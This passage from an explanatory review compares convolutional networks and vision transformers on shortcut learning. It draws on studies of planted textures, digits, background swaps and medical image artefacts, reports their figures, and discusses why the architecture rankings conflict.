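The ranking also depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. The figures above come from training with AdamW, which adapts the size of the adjustment for each weight. When networks were trained from scratch on CelebA with AdamW, the increases were almost the same, at 15.2 points for DeiT-Ti and 15.1 for ResNet-18. With stochastic gradient descent with momentum (SGD), which uses the same learning rate for every weight, the increase was 15.7 points for ResNet-18 but only 6.1 for DeiT-Ti, which made the transformer look far more robust.

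### Shape against texture

Park and colleagues planted a texture instead of a digit or patch. In their first experiment, each artificial image combines one of four shapes with one of four textures, and the shape determines the label. When texture strongly predicted the label during training, a small convolutional network classified 89.4% of the matching images correctly but had a conflict accuracy of only 5.6%. A small vision transformer scored 100% and 3.8%. Both conflict accuracies are far below the 25% expected from random guessing because the networks chose the texture's class in about nine out of ten conflict images. Since both networks failed, the 1.8-point difference between them is little evidence about architecture.

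The second experiment favours networks that use attention. It uses images of handwritten digits with textured strokes. The networks first trained on images in which the texture matched the digit with probability p, then briefly on images in which the texture was a strong cue to the digit.

| Network | p in early training | Conflict accuracy | Texture-choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny convolutional network | 0.25 | 63.3% | 13.5% |
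| Tiny convolutional network | 1.00 | 3.2% | 90.1% |
| Tiny attention network | 0.25 | 95.4% | 1.8% |
| Tiny attention network | 1.00 | 48.0% | 40.1% |

Part of the difference arises because the convolutional network was worse at reading digits to begin with. At p = 0.25, it chose a class that matched neither the digit nor the texture in 23.2% of the conflict images, compared with 2.8% for the attention network. But the attention network kept about half of its conflict accuracy when p rose to 1, while the convolutional network lost nearly all of it. This is the clearest advantage for attention in any of the tests with planted shortcuts. However, it comes from two toy networks on a simple task, and the small transformer in the shape experiment showed no similar advantage.

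Park and colleagues also tested large pre-trained networks, but with their weights frozen. They trained only a simple classifier (logistic regression) on each network's output, using CIFAR-10 photographs with a texture laid over them. They mostly report averages over seven kinds of classifier input, including the outputs of ResNet50 and ViT-B and the raw pixels. In the text, they give exact results only for ViT-B. When the texture matched the class half the time, ViT-B's conflict accuracy was 72.5%, compared with an average of 50.8%. When the texture always matched and the images were reduced in quality, its conflict accuracy fell to 3.7%, although its accuracy on matching images stayed at about 89%.

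For ResNet50, Park and colleagues report only the difference in conflict accuracy, which was 38 to 40 points higher with a texture that matched a quarter of the time than with one that always matched in degraded images. For ViT-B the difference is 69 points, but it starts from a different match rate, so the two can't be compared. Park and colleagues also warn against ranking the networks, which differ in their pre-training and in the number of values they output. In their digit tests, conflict accuracy depended largely on how easily a simple classifier could recover the shape from a network's output. Even a good pre-trained transformer gave little protection once the texture predicted the label perfectly.

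### A digit beside a photograph

The experiment in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* comes closest to testing the large networks that people use. Pinto and colleagues made each image by joining an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class always pairs a zero with a car, and the other always pairs a one with a truck. A network can classify every training image correctly by using the digit, the vehicle or both.

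They fine-tuned 13 models on these images for three passes through the data. The models, all pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, were six versions of BiT, three of ConvNeXt, two of ViT and two of Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows. They then tested each model twice, once with a random digit and once with a random photograph. A network that relies only on the digit should score about 50% in the first test and 100% in the second.

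| Models | Normal images | Random digit | Random photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT (six versions) | 100% | 48.1 to 48.5% | 99.9 to 100% |
| ConvNeXt (three versions) | 100% | 48.2 to 48.8% | 99.7 to 99.9% |
| Swin (two versions) | 100% | 48.7 to 48.8% | 99.6 to 99.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 100% | 48.6% | 99.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | 100% | 52.8% | 95.7% |

All the models relied almost entirely on the digit, even though they had very likely learned to recognise the cars and trucks in the photographs during pre-training. In ViT-B/16, attention gradually concentrated on the digit through the layers, so self-attention helped to select the shortcut.

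ViT-L/16 is a partial exception, because a random photograph changed some of its answers. Its size doesn't obviously explain this, since the largest ConvNeXt and the largest BiT both have more parameters and neither noticeably used the photograph. Pinto and colleagues report one figure per model for each test, so the deviation could be an accident of one fine-tuning run. Even if the deviation is real, an accuracy of 52.8% is close to guessing.

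The test is extreme because no training image penalises a network for ignoring the vehicle. It shows that pre-trained transformers learn an easy shortcut under these conditions, but not whether they would abandon it sooner than convolutional networks if a few images contradicted it.

### Equal cues and a shared order of preference

One might suspect that the digit won because of something peculiar to handwritten digits. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, compared several cues that predict the label equally well. Their images show simple figures on a black background, and during training the colour, size, shape and orientation of a figure all indicate the same class. In the test images, these properties vary independently. For each cue k, they measure

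acc_k = (1/Lᴷ) Σ P[f(x) = i_k], summed over all combinations of cue values

Here L is the number of classes, K is the number of cues, f(x) is the network's output and i_k is the class that cue k indicates. With three classes, a network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for every other cue.

A dense network, a small 20-layer ResNet and a 12-layer vision transformer all relied almost completely on colour. The other cues stayed at 33.3% for the dense network and the transformer, while the ResNet also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. On photographs of faces, all three networks relied more on ethnicity than gender, and more on gender than age. Repeating the training from ten random starting points gave the same order.

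The same cues were thus easy for all three architectures, though the convolutional network relied less exclusively on colour. Scimeca and colleagues attribute the shared order to the complexity of the cues. The smallest version of their ResNet that could memorise the labels had about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape, and even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. They made this estimate only with a convolutional network, so it could miss cues that are simpler for a transformer. They also trained the transformer with a different optimiser from the other two networks, which may have contributed to the difference on colour.

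### Why the rankings conflict

How often a cue matches the label is only part of what determines whether a network uses it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish *predictivity*, how reliably a cue indicates the label, from *availability*, how easily a network can extract the cue. They varied the two separately in artificial data of the form

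x = a_s z_s w_s + a_c z_c w_c

where x is the input, z_s and z_c are the values of the shortcut and the core feature, and w_s and w_c are fixed random directions. The numbers a_s and a_c determine how strongly each feature appears in the input, which is one form of availability.

Any sensible classifier makes some use of a cue that carries information. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure how much more a network relies on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier does. Deep networks relied on it too much when it was more available, sometimes even when it was less predictive than the core feature. This excess grew with the number of layers. For a simplified network with one hidden layer, they derive that the output depends more on the shortcut when

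a_s μ_s > a_c μ_c

Here μ measures how predictive a feature is, and is about 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. In this model, the less reliable shortcut therefore outweighs the core feature once it is about 1.24 times as available. A network without nonlinear steps is not biased toward the more available feature in this way.

They found the same effect in images. A ResNet18 had to classify pictures that contained a circle and a square, each with a colour that indicated the class. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network relied too much on the circle, even though it was the less reliable cue. On Waterbirds, enlarging the bird or removing the colour from the background improved accuracy on images where the bird and background did not match.

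Hermann and colleagues did not test transformers, but their distinction may explain why the ranking of the architectures changes with the cue. The same cue may be more available to one network than to another. A transformer with position embeddings can easily use the position of a white patch, which is harder for a convolutional network that averages over positions at the end. Small filters detect texture well, which would fit the tiny convolutional network's poor result on textured digits. This explanation remains a conjecture until someone measures how easily each architecture extracts each cue before the cue is correlated with the label.

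The number of images that contradict the shortcut also matters, though perhaps more for how much performance drops than for how the networks rank. Averaged over Park and colleagues' frozen networks, conflict accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.9% when the texture matched the class no more often than chance, 44.9% when it matched three times out of four, and only 11.4% when it always matched. Tests without any contradicting images, such as the one with cars and trucks, therefore push all networks towards the same failure and hide differences that might otherwise appear. For Tsoy and Konstantinov's fine-tuned networks, raising the match rate from 15 in 16 to 127 in 128 roughly doubled or tripled the increases in error, but did not change the order of the networks on Waterbirds or on CIFAR-10 with the bold digit. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* uses a wider range, with cues that match the class in 50%,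 80% or 95% of images.

Differences in training also affect the comparison. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) compares networks only within each family, because its transformers were trained on blends of several images and its convolutional networks on simple random crops. Tsoy and Konstantinov fine-tuned all their networks with the same recipe, but the pre-training still differed. DeiT's recipe uses heavy augmentation, and ConvNeXt's designers adopted the transformers' recipe. These two networks also lost the fewest points to the planted digit, so the recipe may explain some of the newer architectures' apparent advantage in the table. It can't explain all of the results, because ResNet-18 still lost fewer points than DeiT-Ti on Waterbirds.

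## How do VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer compare on medical images with artefacts?

The experiments with planted shortcuts described so far either used smaller relatives of VGG16 and ResNet50 or left VGG16 out. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned VGG16, ResNet50 and ViT-B on the same three medical image datasets. On two of them, a planted shortcut harmed the transformer far more than either convolutional network. On the third, all three networks failed almost completely.

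### The images and their artefacts

An artefact is a mark or change in an image that comes from the equipment or the treatment rather than the disease. Medical datasets contain many artefacts, some of which are correlated with a diagnosis. In ISIC2019, a set of 25,331 close-up images of skin lesions in eight classes, rulers and ink marks often appear beside malignant lesions and coloured band-aids near benign ones. Pahde and colleagues added their own artefact, a black circle like the edge of a microscope's field of view, to 20% of the melanoma images.

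HyperKvasir contains 10,662 endoscopy images of the digestive tract. Pahde and colleagues merged its 23 classes into two, disease and no disease, and added a timestamp to 10% of the disease images. In the third task, the networks had to classify 28,878 chest X-rays from CheXpert by whether the patient had an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly). The researchers brightened 10% of the cardiomegaly images. They used 80% of the images in each dataset for training, 10% for testing, and the rest to help choose the training settings.

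The artefacts are rare but reliably predict the label. Every training image with a planted circle shows a melanoma, but most melanoma images have no planted circle, so a network still has to learn what a melanoma looks like. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments, by contrast, every photograph had a digit, and a few of the digits contradicted the label. Some marks may contradict the label in the medical images too, since Pahde and colleagues found natural marks resembling the planted circle and timestamp in some of the unaltered images.

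They tested each network on a clean test set and again after inserting the artefact into every test image. Besides accuracy, they report the false positive rate for the class that carried the artefact in training:

false positive rate = (images of other classes assigned to the artefact's class) / (all images of other classes)

On the second test set, this rate covers only images in which the artefact points to the wrong class, so it is the same quantity as the cue-choice rate in Park and colleagues' texture tests.

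### What the artefacts did to each network

The table shows the results for networks trained with the planted artefacts. The drops and rises are calculated from the reported figures.

| Dataset and artefact | Network | Accuracy, clean → artefact | Drop in points | False positive rate, clean → artefact | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019, black circle | VGG16 | 85% → 25% | 60 | 4% → 88% | 84 |
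| | ResNet50 | 87% → 28% | 59 | 2% → 85% | 83 |
| | ViT-B | 81% → 27% | 54 | 4% → 85% | 81 |
| HyperKvasir, timestamp | VGG16 | 97% → 68% | 29 | 2% → 39% | 37 |
| | ResNet50 | 97% → 60% | 37 | 2% → 48% | 46 |
| | ViT-B | 93% → 42% | 51 | 1% → 70% | 69 |
| CheXpert, brightness | VGG16 | 83% → 52% | 31 | 7% → 58% | 51 |
| | ResNet50 | 81% → 42% | 39 | 9% → 73% | 64 |
| | ViT-B | 80% → 25% | 55 | 12% → 97% | 85 |

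No network was the most robust on all three datasets. On the skin images, ViT-B's accuracy fell the least, but it started with the lowest clean accuracy, so it had less to lose. With the circle in place, the three networks scored within three points of one another, and each labelled at least 85% of the non-melanoma lesions as melanoma. Because all three did so badly, the test is weak evidence about which is more robust.

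On the other two datasets, the order of robustness was clear, with VGG16 first, ResNet50 second and ViT-B last. The order is the same for relative losses. ViT-B lost 55% of its clean accuracy on HyperKvasir and 69% on CheXpert, compared with 30% and 37% for VGG16. The models' clean accuracies on CheXpert differ by no more than three points, so poorer learning of the task is unlikely to explain much of the gap there.

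The CheXpert result for ViT-B is close to the worst possible. In a task with two classes,

accuracy = π · TPR + (1 − π)(1 − FPR)

where π is the share of test images that show an enlarged heart, TPR is the share of those that the network labels correctly, and FPR is the false positive rate. An accuracy of 25% and a false positive rate of 97% imply that π is about 23%, provided that the network also recognised nearly all the true cases. A network that labelled every single X-ray as cardiomegaly would score the same 23%. If the training set has a similar share of cases, Pahde and colleagues brightened only some 500 of its 23,100 images. That was enough to make the transformer label almost any bright X-ray as an enlarged heart.

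Clean accuracy did not reveal this. Pahde and colleagues also trained each network without the planted artefacts, and its clean accuracy was within three points of the figure in the table. For ViT-B on CheXpert, it was 80% whether or not the training data contained the artefacts.

VGG16 did surprisingly well, given that its smaller relative VGG-11 was the worst of the four networks in Tsoy and Konstantinov's test with a digit in the corner of a photograph. The two experiments used different cues that appeared at different frequencies, and VGG16 has large dense layers that VGG-11 lacked in that test. Taken alone, the two results would suggest contradictory general rules about old convolutional networks.

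### Is the architecture responsible?

The gaps between ViT-B and the other two networks on HyperKvasir and CheXpert are too large to come from the choice of test images. The test sets contain about 1,070 and 2,890 images, so the standard error of each accuracy is at most about 1.5 points. Chance in training is harder to rule out, because Pahde and colleagues report one figure for each network and dataset, with no repeated runs from different random starting points. A second run might change an eight-point difference between VGG16 and ResNet50, but it would be less likely to erase the transformer's deficit on both datasets.

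All three networks started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet-1k, which avoids one of the most common faults in such comparisons. However, the weights were trained with different recipes. The transformer's used a version of DeiT's recipe, VGG16's used a much simpler one, and the ResNet50, a slightly modified version called ResNet50-D, used a third. Pre-training can affect how much a network relies on shortcuts even when it hardly affects ordinary accuracy. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of convolutional networks in which those pre-trained on ImageNet were more affected by shortcuts than those pre-trained on RadImageNet, a collection of medical scans, although both groups performed about equally well.

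Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned all the networks for 300 passes through the data, but chose the optimiser and learning rate separately for each one, based on its performance on the validation set. They chose Adam, a close relative of AdamW, for ResNet50, and SGD for VGG16 and the vision transformer.

The learning rates probably did not put the transformer at a disadvantage. VGG16 trained at 0.005 on both datasets, while ViT-B trained at 0.001 on HyperKvasir and 0.0005 on CheXpert. Suhail and Sethi found that higher rates increase reliance on a planted patch, so the lower rates should, if anything, have favoured ViT-B.

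A more important limitation is that Pahde and colleagues did not test networks trained without the artefacts on images with the artefacts inserted, so part of each drop could come from the altered image itself. An unusually bright X-ray might cause errors even in a network that had never learned to connect brightness with the heart. With only two classes, any such error also counts as a false positive. The skin images are better evidence on this point, because the networks assigned nearly all the lesions to melanoma, whereas errors caused by the alteration alone could have been spread over seven wrong classes.

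Network size does not explain the ranking. ViT-B did worst, although it has more parameters than ResNet50 and fewer than VGG16. Nobody has run the same test with ViT-L or with a transformer pre-trained on a larger collection, and we can't infer their performance from ViT-B's.

### A shortcut that is harder to see in the transformer

Pahde and colleagues study how to find and correct shortcuts, and do not rank the architectures. They discuss why shortcuts are difficult to find in the vision transformer. VGG16 and ResNet50 set negative values to zero, so a large activation can naturally be read as a sign that some feature is present. The last layer of a vision transformer has no such step before it, so its values can be positive or negative, and their size does not show how strongly a feature is present.

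This difficulty affected the results on HyperKvasir, where one method sorted the images of each class into groups by the internal features that contributed most to the classification. One of ResNet50's groups clearly centred on the timestamp, but none of ViT-B's did. ViT-B's groups seemed to follow medically relevant features, even though the timestamp had cut its accuracy by 51 points.

Heatmaps, which attribute shares of a network's output to regions of the image, were misleading in the same direction. They gave the timestamp 21% of the relevance for ViT-B, 26% for VGG16 and 45 to 51% for ResNet50, so the transformer would seem to depend on the timestamp least. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Pahde and colleagues consider the usual heatmap methods unreliable for transformers and used a different one for at least some of their images.

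They also measured how well a linear classifier could detect an artefact from a network's activations. They scored the classifier by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random image with the artefact above a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the change in brightness, the AUROC was 1.0 in the final layers of all three networks, yet their accuracies fell by very different amounts. How well the final layers represent the brightness therefore can't explain why ViT-B relied on it most.

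The results differed for the real pacemakers in CheXpert, which appear more often in patients with enlarged hearts. The AUROC was 0.96 for the last convolutional layer of VGG16, 0.95 for the last stage of ResNet50 and 0.86 for the last layer of ViT-B. The lower score may mean that the transformer relied less on pacemakers, but a network can represent an object without using it, and Pahde and colleagues did not measure how the real artefacts affect the accuracy of the three networks.

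### How much do convolutional networks differ among themselves?

The drops for VGG16 and ResNet50 differ by eight points on both HyperKvasir and CheXpert. ViT-B's drop differs from ResNet50's by a further 14 points on HyperKvasir and 16 on CheXpert. The gap between the two convolutional networks is thus about half the gap between ResNet50 and the transformer, so a study that used only one convolutional network could have made the transformer's deficit look much smaller or larger.

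*Shortcut Vulnerability in Medical CNN Architectures*, a project by Oladipo and Pentsos at the University of Detroit Mercy, examines this variation. They add artificial cues to chest X-rays of children and compare AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet50, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121, five convolutional networks from different periods. They train each network on clean and on altered images and test it with and without the cues, a control that Pahde and colleagues lack. They also look for individual filters that respond to the cue. Their poster abstract gives no results, so it does not yet show how far the five networks differ.

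The kind of artefact may matter as much as the kind of network. VGG16's false positive rate in the artefact tests ranged from 39% with the timestamp to 88% with the black circle, though the circle also appeared in a larger share of its class. *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* (Boland and colleagues, 2024) reports that, across several architectures, the visual complexity of a shortcut correlates with how much a medical model relies on it and with the depth of the layer where the shortcut appears. This finding agrees with the order of preference that Scimeca and colleagues observed for colour, size and shape.

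### Hospital marks, drains and different scanners

Few medical studies compare transformers and convolutional networks on naturally occurring artefacts. *Comparison of Vision Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks in Medical Image Analysis* (Takahashi, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 studies published between January 2021 and October 2023. It found a general trend in favour of transformers, but called direct comparisons relatively rare, probably because it is hard to train both kinds of network under the same conditions. The way medical transformers merge many patches into a single summary of the image may be one source of shortcuts, but *Beyond Classification* (September 2026) described this as underexplored.

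Takahashi and colleagues found a trend in performance, but a network can perform well on medical images by using shortcuts. Sourget and colleagues showed this with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network. They trained it on chest X-rays from the PadChest collection after blacking out a rectangle that covered the lungs. The networks still detected fluid around the lungs with an AUROC of at least 0.85 and pneumonia with at least 0.74. A simple model given only the patient's sex, year of birth and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.72 and 0.60. Networks trained on complete X-rays did better on images without the lungs than on images that showed only the lungs.

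Chest drains are a more specific example. Doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung, so a drain in the image usually means that someone has already made the diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a DenseNet-121 that detected collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.94 in images with drains but only 0.77 in images without them, which come from the patients for whom a warning would be useful. Both examples involve only convolutional networks, so they don't show whether a transformer would have done the same.

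One comparison that does favour transformers tests robustness to variations in imaging, not reliance on shortcuts. Chan (2024), in *Vision Transformers are More Robust to Real-World Medical Image Variations*, fine-tuned DeiT-B and DenseNet121 on a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and then altered the images to imitate common variations. As the title states, the transformer was more robust. However, these alterations leave chest drains in the picture, so a network can tolerate them and still rely on a drain.

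*Look What the Probes Dragged In!* summarises a study by Rafferty and Rajan, who tested networks on four large chest X-ray collections. They found no network that was consistently robust when the source of the images changed, and concluded that the properties of the datasets were the main cause of failure. Those properties include label errors and differences between patient populations as well as shortcuts, so the study does not isolate shortcut learning. It does suggest that changing the network is unlikely to fix a model that fails at a new hospital.

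### Attention to text in the corner

X-rays often carry printed text such as a hospital code. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) looked for attention heads that respond to this text. They took a ViT-B pre-trained on general photographs and recorded, for 200 chest X-rays, how much weight the class token gave to each patch in each of its 144 heads. One head in the eighth layer stood out. On the first X-ray they examined, it placed 34.6% of its weight on a single patch with text in the top left corner, where an even spread would give each patch 0.5%.

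Muhumuza and Kalenzi counted an image as affected when the average corner patch received more than twice the weight of the average centre patch. By this measure, 62% were affected. Similar heads in DeiT-B and ViT-L responded to the corner in 88% and 80% of the same images. When they replaced the corner with artificial tissue texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the affected images and hardly changed in the others. Fine-tuning all the layers on X-rays left the share of affected images almost the same, at 62.5%.

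The text may not influence the diagnosis. Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched the head off in a ViT already fine-tuned to diagnose chest X-rays. The predicted label changed for 4.9% of the affected images and 5.2% of the others. Switching off two more heads as well raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. If the heads carried a shortcut based on the text, the predicted label should have changed more often for the affected images than for the others.

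Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that removing three heads is not enough because other parts of the network carry the same information. That is possible, but the result fits equally well with a network that attends to the text without using it. The head already responded to the corner before any training on X-rays, when the network could not have learned that a hospital code predicts a disease. It may be responding to local contrast, which was higher in the corners of affected images. Muhumuza and Kalenzi did not examine a convolutional network, whose filters could detect the same contrast.

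## Do transformers cope better with misleading backgrounds and gender correlations after fine-tuning?

The main evidence that transformers cope better comes from Ghosal and colleagues, who fine-tuned three vision transformers and three BiT models on Waterbirds and CelebA. The two larger transformers outperformed every BiT model on both datasets. All six networks were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, whereas the ViT-B that did so badly on medical images with artefacts was pre-trained only on ImageNet-1k. Other researchers have compared transformers with convolutional networks on Waterbirds and newer datasets, and some found that the transformer did worse.

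### Six networks on birds and faces

BiT models are named by depth and width, so R50x3 has 50 layers, like ResNet50, but three times as many feature maps in each. The Waterbirds and CelebA columns show worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs. On CelebA, the task is to recognise gray hair and the shortcut is gender. The last column shows how often a network's answer stayed the same when the bird moved to another background.

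| Network | Parameters | Waterbirds | CelebA | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86 million | 89.3% | 94.1% | 93.9% |
| ViT-S | 22 million | 85.5% | 91.5% | 93.3% |
| ViT-Ti | 6 million | 71.7% | 88.6% | 77.6% |
| BiT-M-R50x3 | 211 million | 80.5% | 89.8% | 92.9% |
| BiT-M-R101x1 | 43 million | 77.5% | 89.3% | 92.2% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 24 million | 75.1% | 87.7% | 88.9% |

ViT-S beats BiT-M-R50x1, a convolutional network of almost the same size, by 10.4 points on Waterbirds and 3.8 on CelebA. ViT-B has less than half as many parameters as the largest BiT, but beats it by 8.8 points on Waterbirds and 4.3 on CelebA. The standard deviation between runs on Waterbirds was at most two points, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps of this size.

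ViT-B and BiT-M-R50x3 have almost the same average accuracy on CelebA's face images (97.4% and 97.3%), but BiT's mistakes are more concentrated in one group. ViT-B's advantage there is therefore not simply that it is better at the task. On Waterbirds, however, ViT-B also has the higher average accuracy, 96.8% against 94.9%.

ViT-Ti does worse than every BiT model on Waterbirds. It was also the only one of the six models that failed to fit its training images, with 81.6% accuracy on the worst training group compared with 100% for the others. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to its small capacity. It has a quarter of the parameters of the smallest BiT, so its poor result is weak evidence about architecture. Its rank on CelebA is uncertain because its three runs had a standard deviation of 3.9 points, and an appendix to the same preprint lists its accuracy as 84.6% rather than 88.6%.

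None of these networks is VGG16, a standard ResNet50 or ViT-L. The closest to ResNet50 is BiT-M-R50x1, a modified version with much more pre-training than ResNet50 usually gets. Fine-tuning also differed between the families in learning rate, number of steps and image size. The difference in steps may matter less than it seems, because ViT-S's accuracy on the minority images levelled off after about 50 passes through the data, and BiT trained for about 53. But Ghosal and colleagues show no such curve for BiT, so BiT might have gained from longer training.

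### The same bird on another background

In the background-swap test, ViT-B's prediction stayed the same for 93.9% of the pairs and BiT-M-R50x3's for 92.9%. This one-point lead is much smaller than the 8.8-point lead in worst-group accuracy, which the mix of birds may partly explain. About 77% of the birds in the training set are landbirds, and if the pairs have a similar mix, an 8.8-point advantage on waterbirds alone would shrink to about two points over all pairs. Still, the largest BiT is almost as consistent as ViT-B when only the background changes. The transformer's lead is larger between the two networks of similar size, ViT-S (93.3%) and BiT-M-R50x1 (88.9%).

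Ghosal and colleagues also showed the networks photographs of land and water without a bird, and measured how well each network's confidence separated these from pictures of birds. A network that relies on the background should be confident about an empty lake. The AUROC was 0.91 for ViT-B and 0.59 for BiT-M-R50x3, which is only a little better than chance. Even ViT-Ti, at 0.72, did better than all three BiTs. A similar test on CelebA used bald men, who have no hair to classify, and gave a much smaller gap of 0.88 to 0.85. A network could also score badly on this kind of test because it is overconfident about any unfamiliar picture, so the test supports the other results but could not replace them.

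A third dataset, ColorMNIST, uses handwritten zeros and ones on coloured backgrounds. In training, every digit is white, with 90% of the zeros on red or purple and 90% of the ones on green or pink. For the test, Ghosal and colleagues recoloured the background at random from ten colours and made the digit black or white. ViT-B gave consistent answers for 100% of the pairs. All the networks made the most errors on black digits against white backgrounds. Several of the test colours, such as yellow and blue, never appeared in training, so the networks could not have learned to associate them with either digit. The test therefore measures tolerance of new colours at least as much as reliance on the trained correlation.

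### Learning from the exceptions

Ghosal and colleagues attribute the difference to transformers generalising better from the few training images that break the correlation. By the end of training, every network except ViT-Ti correctly classified all 56 training images of waterbirds on land. A network can do this by memorising the images or by learning features that also identify new waterbirds, and on this account the larger transformers did more of the latter.

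To test this, the researchers fine-tuned ViT-S and BiT-M-R50x1 again with fewer and fewer of these 56 images. Both got worse, but BiT declined faster and was close to random guessing once 90% of the images were gone. ViT-S performed better at every step. The preprint shows this only in a graph, and only for one network from each family.

The journal version of the study adds figures from a related experiment, in which Ghosal and colleagues shrank the whole training set but kept the proportions of the four groups. They compared BiT with DeiT-III, a later version of DeiT, here pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with the number of waterbirds on land in brackets.

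| Network | Full set (56) | One quarter (13) | One tenth (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III-Base | 82.5% | 71.7% | 60.6% |
| DeiT-III-Medium | 80.8% | 67.2% | 58.3% |
| DeiT-III-Small | 76.2% | 63.7% | 54.9% |
| BiT-M-R50x3 | 80.5% | 62.1% | 52.2% |
| BiT-M-R101x1 | 77.5% | 65.2% | 53.4% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 75.1% | 63.1% | 49.3% |

When fine-tuned on one tenth of the training set instead of all of it, the transformers lost 21 to 23 points and the BiTs 24 to 28. The difference is in the expected direction but modest, and neither family copes well when it has only five exceptions to learn from. The smaller sets also contain fewer ordinary birds, so some of the loss is unrelated to the background.

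The explanation nearly restates the result, because worst-group accuracy already measures how well a network handles exceptions it has not seen. Alternatively, the transformers may have learned better features in pre-training and so needed the exceptions less. Ghosal and colleagues tested this by freezing the pre-trained weights and training only a linear classifier on top. ViT-B and BiT-M-R50x3 then both had a worst-group accuracy of 68.3%, while ViT-S reached only 35.9%, far below BiT-M-R50x1's 62.1%. The transformers therefore did better only when fine-tuning could change the whole network.

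This counts against the rival explanation but doesn't rule it out. The linear classifier on ViT-S got only 39.3% of the worst training group right, compared with 98.0% for the one on BiT-M-R50x1. A transformer may hold useful information about the bird in a form that a linear classifier cannot use. ViT-B's class token also gives the classifier only 768 numbers, while a ResNet50 gives it 2,048.

### What changed in the journal version

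In the abstract of the March 2022 preprint, Ghosal and colleagues claimed that vision transformers are more robust to spurious correlations than convolutional networks if the pre-training dataset is large enough. They repeated the claim in the version they presented at a workshop that summer. The abstract of the journal version, published in October 2023 under the same title, drops this claim and instead concludes that larger transformers and more pre-training data improve robustness.

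The accuracies for ViT and BiT in the main comparison did not change between the preprint and the journal version. Two CelebA figures for BiT models pre-trained on ImageNet-1k fell, from 90.2% to 84.9% and from 90.9% to 83.1%. The preprint also reported that transformers do much worse than BiT after pre-training on ImageNet-1k. The journal version replaces the DeiT models behind that finding with DeiT-III and describes both families as less robust after this pre-training.

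Ghosal and colleagues also compared ConvNeXt, a convolutional network designed to resemble a transformer, with the Swin transformer on Waterbirds, using ImageNet-21k pre-training. Both models come in three sizes, and at each size they have almost the same number of parameters and operations.

| Size | Parameters (Swin, ConvNeXt) | Swin | ConvNeXt | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 28 million, 28 million | 78.5% | 69.6% | 8.9 |
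| Small | 49 million, 50 million | 83.2% | 74.2% | 9.0 |
| Base | 87 million, 88 million | 87.5% | 76.7% | 10.8 |

This is better evidence for attention than the comparison with BiT only if the ConvNeXt figures are reliable, and they are suspiciously low. ConvNeXt-B is a stronger network than the largest BiT in most other tests, yet here it trails BiT-M-R50x3 by almost four points. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports 88.9% on Waterbirds for ConvNeXt-Large, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and then trained further on ImageNet-1k. This matches Ghosal and colleagues' ViT-B, and the same study found no qualitative difference between the two families. ConvNeXt-Large's size and extra training may explain some of its 12-point lead over ConvNeXt-B, but different fine-tuning settings are probably also a cause. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's version of Waterbirds, ConvNeXt-T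 made the fewest errors of the four networks they tested.

The DeiT-III results also weaken the case that architecture explains transformers' robustness. DeiT-III has nearly the same architecture as ViT but a different pre-training recipe. DeiT-III-Small scored 76.2% on Waterbirds, nine points below ViT-S and only one point above BiT-M-R50x1.

Even that one-point gap depends on the fine-tuning settings. When Ghosal and colleagues used mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images, DeiT-III-Small rose to 79.6% and BiT-M-R50x1 fell to 62.8%, a transformer advantage of about 17 points.

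### A second look at Waterbirds

*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025), a study of a method for correcting trained networks, reports the same ViT-B figures as Ghosal and colleagues, matching to the second decimal and including the standard deviations. The figures match because the study used models that others had already fine-tuned, so they don't independently confirm the result.

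Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned more than 10,000 of their own models for *Change is Hard*. They mainly compared training methods, but an appendix compares ResNet-50 with ViT-B on three image datasets. The table shows worst-group accuracy after ordinary training, with both networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. Where there are two figures, the first is for a final model chosen with knowledge of the groups and the second is for one chosen without it.

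| Dataset | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.5% | 69.9% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 51.4%, 45.3% | 47.5% |
| NICO++ (60 kinds of object in six contexts) | 40.0% | 48.0%, 50.0% |

ResNet-50 does better than ViT-B on Waterbirds and worse on NICO++, while the ranking on CheXpert depends on how the researchers chose the model. Yang and colleagues conclude that the best architecture depends on the dataset. They also tried two other training methods, both designed to protect small groups. Averaged over all three methods and datasets, ResNet-50 leads 61.8% to 59.2% when the groups are known, and ViT-B leads 62.1% to 60.4% when they are not.

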